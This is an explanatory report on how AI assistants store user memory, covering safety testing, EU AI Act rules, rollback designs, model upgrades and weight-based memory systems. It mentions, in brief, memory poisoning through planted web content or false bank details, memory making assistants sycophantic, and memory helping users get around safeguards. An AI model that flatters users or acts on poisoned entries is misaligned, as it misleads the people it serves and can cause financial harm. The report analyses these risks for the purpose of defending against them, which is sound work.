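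Developers can test a sample of users' memory stores rather than every store. If a safety test with the stores of 300 randomly chosen users finds no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. In a product with 100 million users, up to a million people could still have a store that makes the model fail. The result would also apply only to the stores as they were on the day of the test.

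When Anthropic released memory to individual paying subscribers in October 2025, it said it had tested whether memory could reinforce harmful patterns in conversations, make Claude too accommodating, or help people get around its safeguards. It adjusted the feature in response. These are the right risks to test for, given later research on sycophancy and drift, but the announcement included no scores that outsiders could compare with that research. Anthropic's current help page mentions safeguards and evaluations for memory without naming the tests.

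None of OpenAI's three published tests of dreaming measured sycophancy, so a system could score well on all three and still flatter its user. It might even flatter the user more, because accurate recall includes remembering the user's beliefs, which it can then repeat back.

A more informative safety test would run the same model with an empty store, with neutral memories, and with realistic histories of different lengths to show what accumulates with use. Outside researchers have already used parts of this design, such as the neutral memories in the tool-drift study.

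### How the EU AI Act treats systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act has no specific rule for assistants with memory. Its closest provisions concern high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. High-risk systems include those for purposes such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, and some in regulated products such as medical devices. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, its provider must carry out or obtain a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements.

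A later change can make a new assessment necessary. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) quotes the definition of a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them.

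The Act does not settle whether stored memory is learning in this sense. Its definition of an AI system, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, refers to a system that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Article 43(4) also concerns changes to the system, which includes the memory store even though the store is outside the model. The explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 128* describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits an assistant that saves a user's corrections and follows them. But the recital also refers to changes in the algorithm, and a company could argue that a new memory entry is only new input to an unchanged algorithm.

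The first reading seems better, because a system's behaviour can change just as much through memory as through training. Under that reading, the provider of a recruiting assistant that ranks applicants and remembers what recruiters tell it might set limits in the assessment. Memory might be limited to 50 entries, all of them job requirements, and error rates might have to stay within tested limits for different groups of applicants. The assistant would then be allowed to store "Needs a driving licence" but not "Graduates of Northfield University do best", which isn't a job requirement. A ranking that relied on the second entry could take the system outside the assessed limits.

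That second entry could also reinforce itself. The assistant would rank Northfield graduates higher, the company would hire more of them, and their successes would enter memory as further evidence. Article 15(4), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires developers to eliminate or reduce such feedback loops as far as possible in high-risk systems that continue to learn.

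It is harder to set limits in advance on weight updates than on memory. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can bound how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon. Memory has no such bound either, but a provider can restrict the kinds and number of entries it accepts, and empty the store if results leave the permitted range. It can then repeat its original tests on the same weights.

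General assistants fit this scheme poorly. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, notes that they usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare a change with. The analysis comes from a think tank series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, but the gap is real. Schnurr describes a company that gives all its staff a general assistant, which some human resources staff then use to compare candidates. It is unclear whether this makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. Memory could make this harder to determine, since the assistant might gradually learn the department's hiring criteria without anyone deciding to build a recruiting tool.

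A provider may not be able to avoid the high-risk rules by calling its product general-purpose. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the Commission's draft would treat a broadly marketed system as intended for high-risk uses unless the provider consistently excludes them. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples promoted them.

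The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the Commission uses fairly high compute thresholds to decide when modifying a model creates new obligations. Saving memory entries requires no training, so it presumably wouldn't count as modifying the model under those thresholds, however much it changed the assistant's behaviour.

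The high-risk requirements don't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for purposes such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Adding a memory feature might count as such a change, but the growth of an existing memory store probably doesn't.

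Guidance on these questions is incomplete. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk. A Portuguese government list, *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, includes guidance on substantial modifications without a publication date. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on how providers should monitor high-risk systems after release. The European Commission's *Recital 155* says this monitoring is partly meant to catch risks from systems that continue to learn, so the guidance could usefully address memory.

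The EU's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions such as critical infrastructure. This should cover ChatGPT and Claude. The Office can order a company to explain a system, provide access to it and retain relevant data. But if software rewrites a user's profile every few days, an order to retain data can't recover versions the company has already discarded.

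### Proposals for governed memory

Researchers have proposed several ways to make memory easier to control and repair. Most combine a history of earlier versions, a record of where each entry came from (its provenance), and rollback, which returns the system to an earlier state. ChatGPT's version history is a simple example, but it covers only saved memories and isn't available to everyone.

Lam and colleagues propose a more extensive design called SSGM. Software between the model and the store checks proposed entries, filters what the model may retrieve and keeps a permanent log of the original interactions. The check on writing works as follows:

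M′ = M ∪ G(ΔM, M_core)

ΔM is the set of proposed entries, M_core is a set of protected facts, and ∪ means that the system adds G's output to the store. G returns all of ΔM if it is consistent with the protected facts, and nothing if it contains a contradiction.

This rule would keep out some false entries but could also reject true ones. If "Lives in Leeds" is a protected fact, the system can't record the user's move to Glasgow. Lam and colleagues acknowledge this problem but don't yet have a way to tell a legitimate update from an error. As written, the rule would also reject any unrelated true entries the model proposed in the same set.

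SSGM also hides old entries from the model. It gives each one a score for freshness:

w = exp(−(t / η)^κ)

Here t is the time since the system last used the entry, and η (eta) and κ (kappa) set how quickly the score falls. With η at 90 days and κ at 1, both chosen for illustration, an entry unused for a year scores only 0.017. That might be sensible for a note about a holiday, but dangerous for one about a nut allergy. The developer would need different settings for different kinds of information, and someone would have to decide which kind each entry was.

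Lam and colleagues have not built or tested SSGM. They leave three hypotheses for future experiments: that it would limit drift, that access rules would reduce leaks between users, and that checking every entry would slow the system down.

Testing is rare in this field. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory and related topics. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, 66 with forgetting it and only 27 with any form of rollback. None of the 435 reported how often recovery from a corrupted memory succeeded or what resources it required. Motwani's later test of repairs against poisoning is a partial exception, since it measured how many false entries remained after the repairs.

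Rollback can mean several things. Suppose an agent reads an email on 3 March with the wrong bank details for a supplier, saves them, and includes them in a summary on 10 March. It pays two invoices using the summary and is halfway through a third when someone notices the error. Correcting the memory means removing both the saved entry and the summary. Stopping the third payment means reversing the steps the agent has already taken in that task. Recovering the first two payments depends on the bank and whoever received the money, because changing the memory can't reverse them.

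Restoring the store to its 2 March state would remove the wrong details, but also everything true that the agent had learned since. A more precise repair would remove only what came from the email. Ding and colleagues describe a method that does this by withdrawing every entry derived from a deleted source and restoring only those that pass a new check. In tests, it reduced exposure to invalid memories almost to zero. The method needs a complete record of which entries came from which, but ordinary summarisation often destroys that information.

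If the system kept a permanent log of the original conversations, it could instead rebuild its memory without the email. This is possible in principle because the log preserves what the summaries lost. But a language model writes the memory entries and may choose different wording or facts the second time, so the rebuilt store would not exactly match the one the agent would have had without the email. The rebuilt store would need testing too.

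Restoring an agent to an earlier state can itself do damage. The agent may generate a slightly different request for a payment it has already made, and the bank may treat that request as new. Ding and colleagues cite research that addresses this by recording irreversible actions and reusing the recorded result instead of sending the request again. Restoring the agent's memory would then leave the record of its external actions up to date.

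A permanent log also conflicts with a user's right to have her information deleted, because her deleted address stays in the log. If the company can erase log entries, however, it may lose evidence it needs to explain an earlier decision. If it records which entries derive from which, it can find and delete the copies, but it would still have to decide how much evidence to keep about a decision after deleting the personal information behind it.

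Ding and colleagues propose a test that would check many of these functions directly rather than grade the agent's answers. It would check whether a deleted fact had disappeared from every derived copy, whether an expired permission still allowed an action, and whether a retry had repeated something irreversible. They have run a pilot version and leave testing on real systems to future work.

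## What happens to memories when the base model is replaced or trained on them?

When a company replaces an assistant's base model, the memories the assistant has saved about users remain stored, and the new model reads what an older one wrote. Companies can also train a later model on these memories, which may then affect its weights. A few research systems instead turn memories into weights while the assistant is in use.

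### One set of memories, two models

In the earlier notation, an upgrade replaces θ with θ₂ and leaves the store M alone:

y = f(q, R(M, q); θ₂)

After a model upgrade, the assistant may answer the same question differently even though every word of the user's stored memory is unchanged. In the tool-drift experiments, private memories affected some models more than twice as strongly as others. An entry such as "likes to skim novels" might do little harm under one model but lead its successor to choose a superficial data check.

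Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, measured how replacing the model affects recall. They wrote 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each, and used random codes as answers so that no model could know them from training. Two open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, each condensed the histories into notes. Each model then answered questions from its own notes and from the other model's.

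| Notes written by | Llama's accuracy | Qwen's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen | 47.5% | 47.2% |

Accuracy depended far more on which model had written the notes than on which model read them. With the complete histories in context, Qwen scored 91% and Llama 71%. But if a team had replaced Llama with Qwen and kept the old notes, accuracy would have fallen from 37.6% to 33.9%. In the planned test, inherited notes did no worse on average, because the gain from switching models in one direction cancelled the loss from switching in the other.

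Most of the damage happened when the models wrote their notes. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the evidence needed for the answers and Llama's kept 64.5%. Rewriting the notes in the new model's style recovered nothing, although the researchers tried this only in part. A new model therefore can't recover what the old one left out, even if it is better at reading notes.

Accuracy with fixed-field records, such as "project A, deadline, Friday", moved by no more than 0.11 percentage points in either direction after the change. This is a favourable case, because the fields came from the events in the test itself, and nobody has a list of fields that would cover a user's whole life.

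An upgrade can also break retrieval. Search by meaning uses lists of numbers produced by a separate model, and a new version's lists don't match the old ones. When Goyal and Ray reconverted every stored passage with a newer version, accuracy rose from 42.6% to 54.5%, but it reached only 47.5% when they reconverted half. Both versions produce lists of 1,024 numbers, so the software finds less when the versions are mixed but doesn't show an error message.

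To repair inherited notes, a system needs the original conversations. When working from the notes alone, neither model recovered 90% of the accuracy it had with its own notes. With the original histories, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of about $0.76 each. Llama never did, because it ran out of output space every time. Both models are small and old by current standards, so commercial products may lose less accuracy. ChatGPT's dreaming process could in principle rebuild a profile from whatever chats the user has kept. Claude's help page doesn't describe rebuilding topics this way, though Claude can still search the old chats.

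Tests with newer models also suggest that a good memory store remains useful when a different model reads it. In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026), most models scored higher on LoCoMo with memory written by GPT-5.6 Luna than with memory written by Gemini 3 Flash or DeepSeek V4 Flash. The kinds of questions a model answered well depended on the model itself. DeepSeek was better than GPT and Gemini at combining several facts, whichever memory it read, and Qwen 3.8 Flash was consistently best at inferring things from the conversation. After an upgrade, an assistant might therefore get better at one kind of question about its user and worse at another.

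A model can also benefit from lessons that another model recorded on past tasks, even if the other model is weaker. *Learning on the Job* swapped the finished rule stores of its two models. Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without memory, 17.0% with its own rules, and 28.9% with Claude Sonnet 5's rules. Sonnet rose from 24.8% without memory to 31.4% with Mistral's rules, because Mistral had solved some tasks that Sonnet could not. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) also found that coding agents did better with another model's memories than with none, but they did best with their own.

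One proposed remedy is to translate memories for each model. In a pilot test for *Rosetta Memory*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that different wordings of the same memory led models to different answers. They then trained one language model to rewrite entries as they are saved and another to rewrite the store for whichever model is about to read it, giving each translator a profile of the model in question. The translators improved results on three sets of multi-step questions, including with models not used in training. But the memories lasted only for the steps of one question, so the results concern wording and not detail lost over months, and a translator cannot restore a fact that the first model left out.

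### Moving memories to another product

A user who switches assistants can take her memories with her as text. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* explains how. She pastes a prompt supplied by Anthropic into her old assistant to request every stored memory and anything else it has learned about her, in her own words where possible and with dates if available. She then pastes the reply into Claude, which extracts the key information and saves it as separate entries for her to review. To export her memories from Claude, she can view them in its settings or ask Claude to write them out word for word, then save the text in a file.

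In this procedure, memories pass through two models on their way from the old store to the new one. The old assistant generates the list, which may be incomplete, and this is presumably why the prompt ends with a question about whether any entries remain. Claude then selects which entries to keep. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and says that Claude may not always take in imported memories and may drop personal details unrelated to work.

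The list's format includes each entry's date but not its source. If a web page had planted a false preference for some supplier, that preference would reach Claude as text pasted by the user. A system that gives more weight to its user's words than to outside content would then have no basis for discounting it. Users can reduce this risk by reading the list before pasting it.

A full archive of past chats is harder to move. According to Anthropic, exported data can't be imported into another personal Claude account. Users who change accounts can take their memories as text, but Claude can't search the conversations they leave behind.

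### How chats enter the next model's training

Replacing the model leaves memory and weights separate. Training on users' data can connect them.

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. On personal accounts, OpenAI may train on both chats and remembered information when the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* says that free, Plus and Pro users share data for training by default. OpenAI excludes business accounts by default and never trains on temporary chats. It also takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data.

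Anthropic's policy on memory is less explicit. *Is my data used for model training?* says that Anthropic may train on chats and coding sessions from personal accounts if the user allows it, but doesn't mention memory entries. The training data includes the entire conversation, though, so if Claude remembers that a user has moved to Glasgow and recommends a dentist there, the remembered fact becomes part of a chat that Anthropic may train on. Anthropic excludes incognito chats, and also excludes material from connected services such as Google Drive unless someone copies it into the chat.

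Anthropic's pages describe this as something users choose to allow. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that from 25 September 2025 users had to switch training off, whereas before they had to switch it on.

Opting out of training doesn't exclude every conversation in either product. If a user who has opted out gives an answer a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation, and Anthropic may also train on rated conversations. Anthropic can also use chats flagged for safety review to train its safety models.

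Opting out also doesn't remove a user's data from models that have already been trained or from training that has already started, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*. If she opts out in December, a model whose training began in October may still learn from her September chats. Anthropic promises not to use deleted conversations in future training, but deleting a conversation doesn't change existing models.

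Training a later model on a user's chats is unlikely to give it what her assistant has stored about her. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* explains that the company separates chats from the user's ID and filters or obscures sensitive data before training. The next model might learn how people like their tax questions answered, but it would not retrieve her own tax question when she logs in.

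Habits could pass from memory into weights more easily than facts. If memory makes an assistant more agreeable, users rate the agreeable answers higher, and the company trains on those ratings, the next model might agree more with everyone, including people who have memory turned off. This is conjecture, but OpenAI partly blamed GPT-4o's sycophancy in 2025 on a reward based on users' ratings.

### MemVerse: a small model that learns from the store

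*MemVerse* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) keeps a readable store and regularly trains a small model on it. A language model first condenses conversations and text descriptions of images, audio and video into three graphs of things and their relations. One holds lasting facts about the user, another dated events, and the third general knowledge. Each item links back to the text it came from.

The software then collects training pairs. Each consists of a question q and the text r that a search of the graphs returned for it. Training adjusts the small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to reduce

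L = −Σ log P(rₜ | q, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

where rₜ is the token at position t in the retrieved text. L falls as the model assigns a higher probability to each correct token, so the small model learns to imitate the search. As the graphs grow, the software repeats the training with new pairs. When a question arrives, a controller uses a confidence score to choose between the small model's quick recollection and a slower search. A separate model, whose weights stay fixed, writes the answer.

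The table shows LoCoMo scores, which measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Memory available | GPT-4o mini answers | Qwen2.5-7B answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1 | 23.3 |
| Small trained model only | 36.8 | 23.5 |
| Search of the graphs only | 39.9 | 32.1 |
| Full system | 43.4 | 33.8 |

The small trained model helped GPT-4o mini nearly as much as the search did, but it did almost nothing for Qwen. The small model's main advantage is speed. A search took 4.8 seconds with the LoCoMo memories and 25.1 seconds after the researchers had added several gigabytes of unrelated material. Training took about 16 minutes on one processor. The researchers didn't retrain the small model for the larger stores, so they didn't show that it would remain accurate with them.

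People can still read and correct the graphs, but a correction doesn't affect the small model until its next training run. Even then, training starts from the existing weights, so the old fact may persist. It is safer to discard the small model and train a clean copy on the corrected graphs. This takes 16 minutes, which is practical for one user's store but would require a lot of compute for millions.

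### RPMem: memories as numbers that become an adapter

Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RPMem*, store no text for the model to read. After each session, an encoder compresses the conversation into an array of numbers, qₜ, whose size doesn't depend on the session's length. A small trained component called a gate then merges qₜ with the memory so far, hₜ₋₁:

hₜ = zₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) ⊙ qₜ

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the arrays number by number, and the gate sets each value in zₜ between 0 and 1. If a number in the old memory is 0.8, the matching number from the new session is 0.2 and z is 0.75, the result is 0.65. A decoder then turns hₜ into a LoRA adapter for the frozen model that answers the user.

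The developers train the encoder and decoder in advance, adjusting them until the model's answers with the adapter match its answers with the session in context. Storing a new session then takes 0.043 seconds and requires no further training.

On PERMA, a test of remembering users' preferences across sessions, Qwen3-8B scored 85.5% with RPMem, 72.5% with the full history in context and 49.8% with Mem0. The comparison favours RPMem somewhat, because its gate had trained on other users from the same test. On a different test, RPMem scored 38.1% with a gate trained on PERMA and 45.7% with one trained for that test. On a third test, the text-based system LightMem scored 81.3% after 10 intervening turns, compared with 69.8% for RPMem, but RPMem was slightly ahead after 300.

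The adapter also reduced some of the model's general ability. Its score for following instructions fell from 81.7% to 77.9%, and its scores for general knowledge and arithmetic fell by less than two points. Each user's memory takes up 36.6 megabytes regardless of how many sessions it covers, about 265 times as much as the plain text of 64 sessions.

RPMem is unusual among systems that store memories in weights because its memories can still be used after the model is replaced. The array h isn't tied to a particular model, so a company that changes models trains a new decoder and keeps every user's array. When Zhao and colleagues switched models partway through users' histories, accuracy was 85.4% after switching from a 4-billion-weight model to an 8-billion-weight one, and 76.0% after switching in the other direction.

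But nobody can tell from reading the array that the user lives in Glasgow. Nor can anyone subtract one session from it, because a value like 0.65 could have come from countless pairs of numbers. Deleting the adapter removes everything and restores the original model. To remove one session, the company would have to rebuild the array from the others. At the reported speed, replaying 64 sessions would take under three seconds, but the company would need to have kept the conversations, or at least their compressed forms.

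### Fast weights that change within a task

Some models contain small matrices that change as the model reads, known as fast weights. Wu (2026), in *Delta N-gram*, gives the rule that one such design, DeltaNet, uses:

S′ = S − β(Sk − v)kᵀ

S is the matrix, k is a key that represents what the information is about, v is the value to store under it, and β sets the strength of the change. Sk is what the matrix currently returns for that key. If k has length one, the matrix afterwards returns

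S′k = (1 − β)Sk + βv

With β at 1, the new value replaces the old one completely. Loosely, if a user says that a meeting has moved from Tuesday to Thursday, k would stand for the day of the meeting and v for Thursday. The model computes k, v and β as it reads, so the update needs no separate training step. The matrix is cleared at the end of the sequence, which leaves nothing to undo but also means the next conversation starts without the stored values.

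Wu's own system makes such changes last. It uses a model with a built-in table, and the last two or three tokens determine which rows the model reads. The original table T⁰ stays fixed, and new information goes into a patch Δ, so the model reads T⁰ + Δ. Each user can have a separate patch, and clearing it restores the original model exactly.

So far the patch stores little. A small prototype kept all 16 of its test facts after a second round of writing, while ordinary training on the same table kept two to four. But the prototype failed when the questions were reworded. In a larger model, writing material from seven tasks reduced the number of correct answers by 12 out of 448. Wu could trace over 98% of one disturbance in the model's internal activity to eight rows, which is far more precise than anyone can manage with ordinary weights. Clearing those rows also removed their benefit.

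| System | What people can inspect | Removing one item | After a change of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text memory | The entries | Delete the entry and its copies | New model reads the same text |
| MemVerse | The graphs, but not the small model | Correct the graphs and retrain a clean small model | Graphs and small model carry over |
| RPMem | No readable content | Rebuild the array without that session | Array carries over once a new decoder is trained |
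| DeltaNet fast weights | No readable content | Start a new sequence | Nothing to carry over |
| Delta N-gram | Which rows changed, but not what they mean | Clear rows, which other items may share | Patch depends on the original model's table |

### What companies have released

OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages describe storing text memories for each user and training later models on pooled data. They don't describe any feature that updates weights for one person or during a conversation. OpenAI writes that it improves its models "continuously", but gives no schedule for training on chats. Dario Amodei's remarks in February about continual learning at Anthropic were a forecast, not a product announcement.

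Alibaba has gone further in published research. Its Qwen unit helped develop RPMem, whose code is public, and according to Wu, its Qwen3.8 model has layers with fast weights. Those layers adapt only within a sequence. Cursor's Composer is still the product closest to continual weight updates.

### Unsettled design questions

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* lists several choices that systems combining text and weights leave open, including which store should prevail in a conflict. Suppose an adapter learned in spring that the user lives in Leeds, and a text entry from November records her move to Glasgow. The model receives both at once:

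y = f(q, R(M, q); θ + Δθ)

This formula doesn't give the newer fact priority. Preferring the stored text over the weights seems sensible for facts about the user, since an entry can have a date and the user can correct it. But the same preference would let a poisoned entry override something the model had learned correctly, and for safety behaviour the developer would want the weights to prevail. MemVerse avoids mixing the two by choosing a route for each question. But if its small model assigns high confidence to an outdated answer, the system may never search the graph that contains the correction.

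It is also unclear when an entry should be trained into the weights. The paper recommends this for knowledge that is stable, well tested and often used. Frequency of use alone would be a dangerous criterion, because a planted rule that the system retrieves in every session would qualify sooner than most true entries. A developer could also require a known source, a period without contradictions, and a comparison of the model's answers with and without the entry.

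Training on a memory is easiest to undo if the stored text remains the master copy. Ding and colleagues warn that deleted records can survive in parts of a system that were derived from them, and an adapter is one of those parts. Suppose a system trains a new adapter for a user every Saturday. It saves false bank details on 3 March and trains on them on 7 March, and someone finds the error on 20 March. If the company has kept the adapter from 28 February and a list of the entries behind each version, it can restore that adapter and retrain it without the false entry. If it has kept only the latest adapter, it can either remove that adapter entirely or train against the error, though the correction may not hold.
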